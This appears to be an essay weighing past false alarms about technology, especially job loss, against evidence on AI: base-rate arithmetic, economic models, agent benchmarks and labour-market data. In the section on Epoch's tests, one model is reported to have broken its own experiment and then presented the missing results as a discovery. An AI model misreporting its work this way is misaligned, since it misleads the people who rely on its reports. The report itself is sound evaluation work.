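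As a result, the outcome column for this class is mostly blank. Orben writes that evidence did not calm people down in any of these cases. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictions on them. People eventually stopped asking whether comics were harmful, although nobody had shown that they were harmless. Adolescent aggression continued, and others later blamed it on video games.

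Other writers judge earlier alarms despite the missing information. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, an article on fear of technology within psychology, holds that once a technology is in mass use, early concerns about it prove inflated and then simply inaccurate. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points to "privacy panic cycles" around portable cameras, drones and wearable devices. It suggests that some present worries about AI may fade in the same way, but accepts that others are genuine.

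The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, fills in the same blanks with the opposite answer. Books did weaken the ability to recite epic poems from memory, machines did put textile workers out of work, and television and the internet, algon33 asserts, did destroy people's ability to read complex works. That last claim is much less certain than the one about textile workers. But the essay has a point about standards. A society that has adapted to a change no longer sees it as a loss, and so marks the people who predicted the change as wrong. (One can play this game in both directions. In the 1980s some parents feared that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead teenagers to Satanism, and it did not.)

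Fading concern is weak evidence of safety. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Hardly anyone now complains about writing, which Socrates thought would make learners forgetful. If familiarity alone can end a fear, the fear will fade whether or not the harm was real. It will also appear either way, so public worry about a new medium has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of harm.

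Orben does not conclude that new technologies are safe, and has since put more weight on the danger of missing real harms. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that research on digital harms is now too slow to hold companies to account. They say companies leave safety research to outside scientists, restrict the data those scientists need, and then cite the lack of firm evidence as a reason not to regulate.

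### How far the base rate moves

The table applies Laplace's rule to each class, with more than one way of marking the outcomes.

| Class | What counts as a true alarm | True alarms | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job alarms, strict list | Lasting mass unemployment | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Job alarms, relaxed list | Lasting mass unemployment | 0 of 8 | 10% |
| Job alarms, relaxed list | Lasting damage to whole trades or regions | At least 3 of 8 | 40% |
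| Alleged health scares, settled cases | A real risk | 28 of 32 | 85% |
| The same, with unregulated alarms counted as false | A real risk | 28 of 43 | 64% |
| The same, with every other case counted as false | A real risk | 28 of 88 | 32% |
| Media panics | Harm that people still worry about once the next medium arrives | 0 of 6 | 13% |

The three cases of local damage are the handloom weavers, the farm workers and miners who lost their livelihoods in the years around Wiener's warning, and the factory workers in the decades after Leontief's warning. Automation was a large cause of their troubles, though not the only one. The six media are novels, radio, comics, television, video games and social media. Their row should carry little weight because its outcome rule measures attention more than harm.

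An observer can therefore start anywhere from 10 to 85 percent and claim that history supports the figure. Averaging the rows would make no sense, because they concern different questions. It is better to choose the class whose feared harm and supposed mechanism are closest to the present case. For the claim that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, that class is the list of job alarms, which gives a starting figure of about 10 to 14 percent. For the claim that AI will ruin some occupations while the country as a whole prospers, the figure is 40 percent or more, so it is a mistake to dismiss that claim by quoting the lower figure.

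None of the rows says much about loss of control, whose precedents need separate treatment.

Newer worries can be hard to classify. A model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that if AI answers people's questions for them, they may stop producing the shared knowledge on which both they and the AI depend. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) lists five objections to this argument, one of which is the long record of similar alarms about thinking. The other four concern the model itself. It predicts collapse only if people cut their mental effort sharply as AI becomes more accurate, and nobody has measured how sharply they do. The number of questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, which is some evidence of a decline in shared knowledge, but programmers may have moved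 their discussions elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how sharply people cut their effort, which would soon make the record of past alarms much less important.

### Cases that never reach the list, or reach it wrongly marked

Even a compiler with good rules works from a record that other people have left, and that record has gaps.

People tend to forget true alarms because they get used to the harm and to the precautions against it. The European Environment Agency's studies of ignored warnings cover products such as mercury and vinyl chloride, which few people would name as examples of technology alarms. Leaving out such cases can change an estimate a lot. If 3 of 20 alarms were true, Laplace's rule gives an 18 percent chance that the next one is true. Someone who overlooks those three counts 17 false alarms and gets 5 percent. Forgetting probably has little effect on the list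 of job alarms, however, because economics textbooks would discuss any case in which machines had put a tenth of a country's workforce permanently out of work.

When a warning leads people to prevent a harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Two critics later called this one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". But in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture had ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which hinders the formation of these compounds. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the compounds. Nobody knows how many cancers this prevented, if any, so the case can't be counted as either a false alarm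 or a correct warning. Warnings about the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug are hard to classify for the same reason.

Governments have acted on job alarms too, with public works in the 1930s and a tax cut in 1964, so some of the zeros in the list may be harms that were prevented. The record is still reassuring if ordinary increases in spending were enough to prevent mass unemployment then and would also work against unemployment caused by AI.

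National averages hide severe local harm, as they did in coal mining. *Technological Unemployment*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, tried to estimate the hidden loss among American men between 25 and 54. The share of them working or looking for work fell from about 97 percent in the 1950s to about 88 percent. Even on generous assumptions, the essay attributed only about three percentage points of that fall to a lack of decent work. The hidden damage was real but well short of mass unemployment, so it does not change the zeros in the strict count.

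Warnings that everyone will die raise a different problem, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. If 1,000 worlds each faced three dangers in turn, and each danger had a one-in-two chance of killing everybody, about 125 worlds would survive all three. Historians in each of those worlds could write that three warnings of extinction did not come true, just as historians could in a world that had never been in danger.

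Philosophers disagree about what a survivor should infer. Some argue that a clean record is no evidence of safety, because survivors could not have observed anything else. Others argue that survival is evidence of safety, because it is more probable in a safe world than in a dangerous one, here by eight to one. Either way, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems when the feared outcome would have left no one to record it. This problem doesn't arise for job loss or for disasters that kill only some people, because others remain to record what happened. Someone judging the danger of extinction should therefore count smaller disasters and near misses.

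### When the cases are not independent or not alike

Laplace's rule treats each past alarm as an independent trial, but the alarms about jobs were not independent. In 1984 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson warned that leaders should give up full employment as a goal, and he cited Leontief's warning of the year before. Adding Nilsson to the list would therefore count one argument twice.

The outcomes were also connected, which matters more. According to ITIF, George Terborgh's *The Automation Hysteria* (1966) found that warning after warning rested on the mistaken belief that machines would soon produce more than people could want to buy. If the alarms all failed because people kept finding new things to want, eight failures are closer to one observation repeated eight times than to eight independent tests.

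Statisticians who run surveys face the same problem when they interview several members of one family. They estimate how many independent cases a sample is worth with this formula:

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* measures how strongly the outcomes are correlated, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always match. If *r* is 0.3, eight alarms count as about 2.6 independent ones, twenty count as only about 3, and no list, however long, counts as more than about 3.3. Putting these figures into Laplace's rule is a rough approximation, but it shows that a long list of related failures may provide hardly more evidence than a short one.

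Even independent cases can differ from the new one in ways that matter. Someone compiling the count might think a power loom is only half as informative about AI as another AI system would be, and can then count it as half a case. The next table shows both adjustments. In each cell, the first figure is the chance that the alarm is true based on the count alone, and the second is the chance after adding evidence that is five times as likely if the alarm is true as if it is false.

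| | Eight false alarms | Twenty false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and fully comparable | 10%, then 36% | 4.5%, then 19% |
| Related outcomes (*r* = 0.3) | 22%, then 58% | 20%, then 56% |
| Each case counts as half | 17%, then 50% | 8%, then 31% |

Discounting every case by the same amount still assumes that AI differs from earlier machines only in degree, and some people suspect that it differs in kind. The Slate Star Codex essay presents strong versions of both intuitions. Machines have failed to cause lasting unemployment so consistently that a claim that they are about to start deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a perpetual motion machine. But if an android could do everything a person does, only better, for a dollar an hour, no employer would pay a human more than that, regardless of how earlier machines affected employment.

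The essay also cites England's working horses, whose good record ended as abruptly as it did for Leontief's American horses. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, decades after the railways arrived, and had fallen below two million by 1924.

To allow for both possibilities, suppose an observer is 80 percent sure that AI belongs with the earlier machines, and puts the chance of lasting mass unemployment at 40 percent if it does not. Both numbers are invented, and no list of past alarms can supply them. With eight false alarms, the chance is 10 percent if AI is like the earlier machines, so the overall chance is 16 percent (80 percent of 10 percent plus 20 percent of 40 percent). Twenty false alarms reduce it to 12 percent. An infinite number would reduce it only to 8 percent, because the past cases bear only on the possibility that AI is like them. Optimists and pessimists about jobs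 disagree mostly about what those two numbers should be, which helps explain why longer lists of failed predictions rarely change anyone's mind.

An observer can easily count one fact twice. If the observer leaves the looms out of the class because AI can reason and looms cannot, AI's ability to reason has already affected the starting probability, and should not also be used as evidence that multiplies the odds. Reports that share a source should also be counted only once. Two independent findings, each five times as probable under a true alarm as under a false one, would raise a probability of 10 percent to about 74 percent. Two newspaper stories about the same payroll figures count as one finding, and would raise it to only about 36 percent.

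### The coffee objection

Scott Alexander thinks most people who appeal to past false alarms are doing something less respectable than counting them to estimate a probability. He calls the usual argument "coffeepocalypse", after the claim that because people once worried about coffee and it turned out fine, AI will turn out fine too. To show what is wrong with this reasoning, he offers a parody in which AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly believed that halibut were not.

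Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and found a similar one among people worried about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. The story is a good reason to avoid overconfidence, but a single mistaken claim of impossibility doesn't show that superintelligence is coming, just as a single mistaken panic doesn't show that it is safe. Either example can refute someone who claims absolute certainty, but few people do.

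Laplace's rule quantifies Alexander's complaint about hand-picked examples. One false alarm drawn at random would lower the estimated chance that an alarm is warranted from 50 to 33 percent. A false alarm that someone went looking for should not lower the estimate at all, because the search would have succeeded whatever the true rate was.

The best reply is that a person who mentions coffee may be pointing, clumsily, to a whole class of failed warnings that the listener already knows about. With written rules for what counts as a warning and a full list of cases, the class can be used to calculate a base rate, and Alexander's complaint about selection no longer applies. The similarity between the warnings is also somewhat informative. When people make almost the same complaint about writing, novels and radio, it probably comes more from the people than from the inventions, so hearing it again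 about AI is a poor reason to worry.

This reply does not justify including coffee in the count, because coffee belongs in neither a class of job alarms nor a class of dangerous machines. It also does not answer an argument that rests on something other than the fact that people are alarmed.

Alexander doubts that even a fair sample of past worries would matter much, because we usually have plenty of direct evidence about whether something is dangerous. That is right for coffee or tobacco, since doctors can study the people who consume them. But there is still little direct evidence about whether AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, so the count deserves more weight than Alexander allows. After eight independent false alarms, the evidence would have to be nine times as probable if the new alarm were true as if it were false to make the forecast as likely as not. If the eight failed largely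 for one shared reason, somewhat less than four times as probable would be enough, and if that reason no longer holds, the failures give very little reason to doubt the new alarm.

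## Checking whether what defeated earlier job alarms still holds

Past false alarms are a good guide to the next alarm only if whatever made them false still holds. A town below a dam can reasonably be reassured by eighty years without a flood while the dam is sound, but if engineers find a crack in it, that record is almost no guide to the coming winter.

Four causes did most to keep earlier machines from creating lasting mass unemployment:

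- Machines could do some tasks and not others, so employers still needed people beside them.
- Machines made goods cheaper, and people bought more of them or spent the savings on something else.
- New tasks appeared that only people could do.
- Adoption took decades, which gave workers and schools time to adjust.

These causes depend on one another. Extra spending creates jobs only if it still takes people to supply what the buyers want, for instance.

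### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever cost less. Displacement moves a task from people to machines. The productivity effect occurs when machines cut costs, so the economy produces and buys more. Reinstatement adds new tasks in which people have the advantage.

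Suppose a small economy produces $10 million of goods a year with 100 workers. Production takes ten tasks, each of which accounts for a tenth of all spending, and people do eight of them. Then:

pay per worker = output × share of tasks that people do ÷ number of workers

| | Tasks people do | Output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | $10 million | $80,000 |
| Machines take over two tasks | 6 of 10 | $10 million | $60,000 |
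| Lower costs raise output by a tenth | 6 of 10 | $11 million | $66,000 |
| Two new tasks replace two old machine tasks, and people do them | 8 of 10 | $11 million | $88,000 |
| The same, but machines do the new tasks | 6 of 10 | $11 million | $66,000 |

Without new tasks for people, output would have to rise by a third before pay returned to its old level. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that replace people while barely raising output "so-so" technologies, and these hurt workers most. The example assumes that everyone keeps a job and that pay adjusts. If contracts or a minimum wage held pay at $80,000, a wage bill of $6.6 million would cover only 82 or 83 jobs, and the loss would show up as unemployment.

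Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated these forces for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They inferred both figures from changes in labour's share of income within industries, but weaker unions or more powerful employers can also reduce that share. If these estimates are right, reinstatement, one of the reasons the alarm of the 1960s proved wrong, had already weakened before chatbots came into use.

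### Work that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence that new tasks matter comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on its forms and adds new ones as they appear. Autor and his co-authors compared successive editions of the index and estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The additions include mental-health counsellors, conference planners and wind turbine technicians.

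The 60 percent is an estimate because the official figures count workers by broad occupation, not by title. A new title may also be a new name for an old job, though the researchers tried to screen out simple rewordings. Even if they missed many, a forecaster in 1940 could not have foreseen most of the remaining growth in work.

They also matched the job titles with the text of patents. New titles tended to appear in occupations where inventions improved or extended what workers produced, rather than where inventions took over their tasks. Until 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but after 1980 it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

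The record shows that new work arrived in large amounts. Until recently, only people could take it on, because a machine such as a tractor could not switch to a new occupation such as conference planning. The record therefore cannot show that new work must go to people.

### What AI can and cannot do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much existing computer work AI agents can do. An agent is a model that uses a computer and works through many steps alone. The test uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. They range from architectural drawings and product designs to animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work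 as at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Judges rated 46 percent of the agents' work as poor quality and 36 percent as incomplete, including 8-second videos when the client had wanted 8 minutes. By the summer of 2026 the best success rate was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

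Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent in the summer tests up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. A business would give an agent similar help, so the gain is real, but some of it came from learning how to use the models. Long projects were no safer from automation, since the agents' success rate did not fall as the hours a professional had needed increased. The agents still could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

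The projects are easier to hand over than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because the tasks are well defined and self-contained, even high scores would not mean AI could take over a digital profession from end to end.

Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on something closer to a job. They gave six models 11 tasks from the group's own work, along with roughly the background a new employee would receive (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements. They did well at coding and data analysis and badly at work that called for judgement.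 One model set up an experiment so that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the AI systems it was testing.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 came closest to the employee standard, with an average of 82 percent.

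AI's scores of 41 percent on freelance projects and zero on Epoch's tasks can both be right, because a freelancer's client wants one acceptable product, whereas an employer also wants someone who notices when the experiment is broken. The zero also slightly understates what AI can do. Hong and colleagues dropped a charting task once a model could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops such tasks always consists of what AI has not yet mastered.

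The remaining limits on AI depend less on how hard a task is than on where it happens. *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) describes two jobs at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman thinks AI directed by senior staff could do 95 percent of the junior job, because it consisted of analysis and drafting. It could not do the job of chairing the Council, which is mostly meetings, briefings and testimony to Congress. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

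So the first cause still holds, but it is much weaker than a year ago. There are many tasks that AI still cannot do, but it would be rash to assume that it will remain unable to do any particular computer task for a decade.

### Whether AI can do the new tasks too

Mazeika and colleagues use the pocket calculator to explain why AI might differ from earlier machines. When calculators replaced the clerks who did sums by hand, the clerks learned other work that calculators could not do. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work would probably be general enough to learn new remote jobs as they arose. That would put the economy in the last row of the table above instead of the second-to-last.

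A video game offers a small piece of evidence about whether AI skills carry over to new tasks. The strategy game *Slay the Spire* is almost ten years old, so models have been trained on a great deal of text about it, but its sequel came out only this year. According to Mantell and Stewart, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of games at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's, which is somewhat easier. Top human players win about 85 and 95 percent, respectively. The model's skill carried over to a game that its training covered much less, though it stayed well behind the best people at both. However, a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, which new occupations usually lack at first.

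The most obvious new task today is checking AI's work. When the Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index, it passed 17.9 percent of one AI model's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3 percent. In one case, the AI had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but a judge had to open the 3D file the client had ordered to see that it contained only a crude lump.

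That work may not stay with people. The second agent in the Center's tests, which criticises drafts before anyone sees them, already does some of it and improves the results. For now, new tasks suit people because they tend to be badly defined, and the models are weakest at badly defined work. The clerks had a different kind of protection, because the calculator was never going to get better at other jobs.

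### Whether cheaper output still creates jobs

Bank tellers are the usual example of demand protecting jobs. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the country had about 550,000 tellers in 2010, up from 500,000 in 1980. The essay *Technological Unemployment* quotes David Autor's explanation, based on work by the economist James Bessen, that the machines made branches cheaper to run. By 2004 the average branch employed over a third fewer tellers than in 1988, but cities had over 40 percent more branches, and tellers spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

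Those two changes roughly cancelled out, so teller jobs only narrowly avoided a decline. Deregulation unrelated to cash machines helped by letting banks open more branches. The example also stops in 2010, and the number of tellers has fallen since then as customers moved from branches to their phones.

Whether demand saves an occupation depends on how much more of its work people want when the price drops. Furman estimates that ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's 35 staff did. To keep all 35 busy, the White House would have to want three and a half times as much economic advice, which seems unlikely because the advice is for one person, the president. Software might be different, because many small firms want programs they cannot now afford.

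An occupation can shrink without reducing total employment, because people spend what they save from lower prices on other things. The mistake behind the Triple Revolution memorandum was to assume that people would run out of things to want, and AI gives no reason to expect that. But demand creates jobs only where employers still need people to do the work. If people spend their savings from cheaper legal advice at restaurants, the money will pay for cooks and waiters, but if they buy more legal advice, it may pay mostly for computing. Earlier alarms failed partly for this reason, and it still holds as long as a large part of what people buy needs human work.

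### How fast AI is spreading

AI reached the market faster than most earlier inventions. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about five years later, in November 2022. The 1960s Commission considered fourteen years typical.

Generative AI then spread quickly among individuals. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39 percent of working-age American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had taken three years to reach about 20 percent. But the same survey implied that AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

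In a more recent survey, from 2026, Epoch AI asked American workers whether AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said it does, for at least one of ten tasks. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7 percent. That is quick for a technology four years after its commercial launch, but it is far from replacing whole workers, since a colleague who loses one task usually has others.

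Adoption could speed up abruptly when an agent becomes reliable enough to be worth the money, even without a dramatic change in the model. In the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full sum, each success would have cost about $950, more than the $633 that professionals charged on average. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3 percent, each success would cost about $363. A client would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded, and the projects that agents complete may be cheaper than average.

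The old lags have shortened, but the evidence on whole jobs is still consistent with a process that takes many years. In the earlier invented example, an observer who was 80 percent sure that AI belonged with past machines estimated a 16 percent chance of lasting mass unemployment. If this evidence lowered the observer's confidence to 50 percent, that estimate would rise to 25 percent.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

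Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-developed case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet. They expect the economic effects of AI to be as large as the effects of those technologies and to take decades.

They distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Methods can improve very quickly, but training, regulation and management set the pace of the later steps. For instance, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost twenty years after the first power stations opened. Factory owners gained little by replacing the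 steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their buildings so that each machine could have its own motor.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. They think experiences like this will keep people in charge of important decisions. More and more jobs would then consist of instructing, monitoring and correcting AI systems, much as factory workers moved from lifting things to running the machines that lift them.

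The sharp rise in the Remote Labor Index weakens one part of this argument but does not refute it, because the argument depends on how organisations behave, not on AI lacking ability. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that high marks in tests such as bar exams reveal little about how well AI does real work, but the Index consists of real work. The argument is also weaker if agents can take over roles that already exist for people, because firms can then skip much of the reorganisation. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electricity, whereas Epoch could give a model a Google account and the documents that a new employee would read.

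Their account is more convincing about responsibility. A company that hands work to an agent still needs someone to answer for the results, and being able to do 82 percent of what an employer requires is not enough. This argument would become hard to defend if large firms began running whole departments without human supervisors and their competitors had to follow.

### If machines could do all work

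Some economists ask what would happen if AI systems and robots could eventually do every task, though not all of them claim that this is near.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), rank tasks by how much computation they require. As computing power grows, machines take over harder and harder tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks left, people can move on to those and wages can rise indefinitely. If human work has a maximum difficulty, wages rise at first because labor is scarce while everything else is plentiful. Later, too many people compete for too few remaining tasks and wages collapse, possibly before machines can do all of them. Good wages in the early years of automation therefore can't show which scenario is true.

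A common objection is that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can check 50 contracts or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can check one contract or teach one lesson. The machine is better at both, but each lesson it teaches takes time in which it could have checked five contracts, while a person who teaches a lesson gives up checking only one. As long as machine time is scarce, the economy produces more if people teach and machines check contracts.

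This is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks people become useless once machines can do everything better, but it does not settle what people would earn. If a machine can teach an equally good lesson in a tenth of an hour, no school would pay a person more for the lesson than that machine time costs. A teacher could earn up to $30 a lesson when machine time costs $300 an hour, but only up to $3 if it falls to $30 an hour.

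Restrepo reaches a similar result for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Once computing can do all work and continues to grow, machines take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep some of the less essential work. Their wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Pay need not fall with it. If output grew a hundredfold and wages stayed the same, labour's share would drop from 60 percent to 0.6 percent, but workers would be no poorer. Whether wages rose or fell would depend on how scarce computing remained and how useful people were compared with it.

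Working horses are the closest thing to a real example of labour becoming worth less than its upkeep. *Technological Unemployment* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on their decline in England. Railways took over long-distance haulage and steam engines took over driving machinery, but horses still ploughed, pulled canal boats and hauled wagons over short distances. An observer in 1900 could have said that seventy years of steam had failed to put them out of work. The internal combustion engine then took over these remaining tasks. Clark notes that there was still a wage at which every horse could have kept working, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

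The comparison with horses has limits. Employers wanted horses almost entirely for pulling and carrying, so one new kind of engine could take over nearly all of their work, while people do thousands of different things. Many customers will also pay for a human nurse, priest or footballer because the person is human. And unlike horses, people can own the machines or tax them, so their income need not depend on wages.

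None of this guarantees good pay in the meantime. In 2025 Susskind saw few signs that AI was dramatically changing the number of jobs, but did see signs that new technologies were affecting the nature of work much as machinery did in the Industrial Revolution. Unemployment could therefore be low, as forecast, while most people earn less than before, so checking whether the alarm about jobs is warranted means tracking pay as well as employment.

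## Reading the labour-market evidence

When a group of workers starts to do badly, there are three main explanations. It could be ordinary churn, since firms and jobs open and close all the time. The economy could be weak, so employers of every kind need fewer people. Or AI could be doing work that people used to do. Most statistics fit more than one of these explanations, so it helps to write down what each one predicts before looking at the figures.

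| Sign | Ordinary churn | Weak economy | AI replacing labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI can do, compared with other jobs | No lasting gap | A gap only where sales or borrowing costs matter more, as in building work | A gap that widens as AI improves, mostly where people hand whole tasks to it |
| Hiring and layoffs | Both near their usual rates | Hiring falls and layoffs rise in most kinds of work | Hiring falls in exposed jobs, perhaps followed by layoffs |
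| Pay | Grows at its usual pace | Grows more slowly nearly everywhere | Grows more slowly in exposed jobs than elsewhere |
| Output per hour | Grows at its usual pace | Grows slowly, since firms keep staff who have too little to do | Speeds up, first in the industries that use AI most |
| After total spending rises | Little change | Joblessness falls | Output recovers, but the exposed jobs do not come back |

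The 1964 tax cut made it possible to apply the test in the last row to an earlier generation of machines. The test cannot yet be applied to AI, because the United States has not had a recession and recovery since ChatGPT appeared.

The effects of earlier over-hiring can also easily be mistaken for those of AI. Office employers, especially technology companies, hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back, which alone would reduce hiring in exactly the jobs that AI can do. But this kind of correction should stop once staffing returns to its earlier trend, and it does not explain why the losses are worst where people use AI to automate tasks.

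### The national totals

American unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

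Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear because the two figures come from separate surveys, one of households and one of employers, and because the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the three-month average gain of 47,000 jobs was enough to keep unemployment from rising because net immigration was adding almost no one to the workforce. The staffing firm 4 Corner Resources reported that two Federal Reserve economists put the number of new jobs needed each month to keep unemployment steady at nearly zero, down from the old rule of thumb of 150,000 to 200,000.

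Slow job growth is therefore poor evidence of automation at present, because it is expected in a country whose workforce has almost stopped growing. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also pointed to high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back on hiring. Researchers have to look for any effect of AI in particular occupations.

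### How researchers measure exposure

Most studies sort occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compare employment in the more and less exposed occupations. One widely used score, published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Raters judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model could save that much time on its own, a half if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If bookkeeping had ten equally important tasks, with four scoring 1, two scoring a half and four scoring 0, its exposure would be 0.5.

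Anthropic's Economic Index measures use instead. It counts how many conversations with Claude, the company's model, concern each task, and records whether people hand the task over or work on it with the model. This is closer to what happens in offices, but it covers only one company's customers.

Neither measure is a forecast of job loss, and the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) found that many highly exposed occupations are likely to grow. More educated workers also tend to be more exposed, so anything that has made life harder for recent graduates since 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

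### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

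Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026, which is 19 percent less than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The much-quoted 19 percent is therefore a shortfall relative to less exposed jobs, and nearly half of it comes from growth in those jobs.

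Experienced workers had no comparable gap. With all ages combined, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The researchers found no sign of widespread displacement.

Several details match the last column of the table of signs. The shortfall widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later. It came from reduced hiring, while the rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell. The declines were greatest where people used Claude to automate tasks. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. That fits AI replacement less well, though wages often adjust slowly and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

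Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main rival explanations by adjusting for them. The next table gives the change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The data come from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Relative change | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
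| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates are an obvious possible explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Adjusting for them did not change the result. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software and finance.

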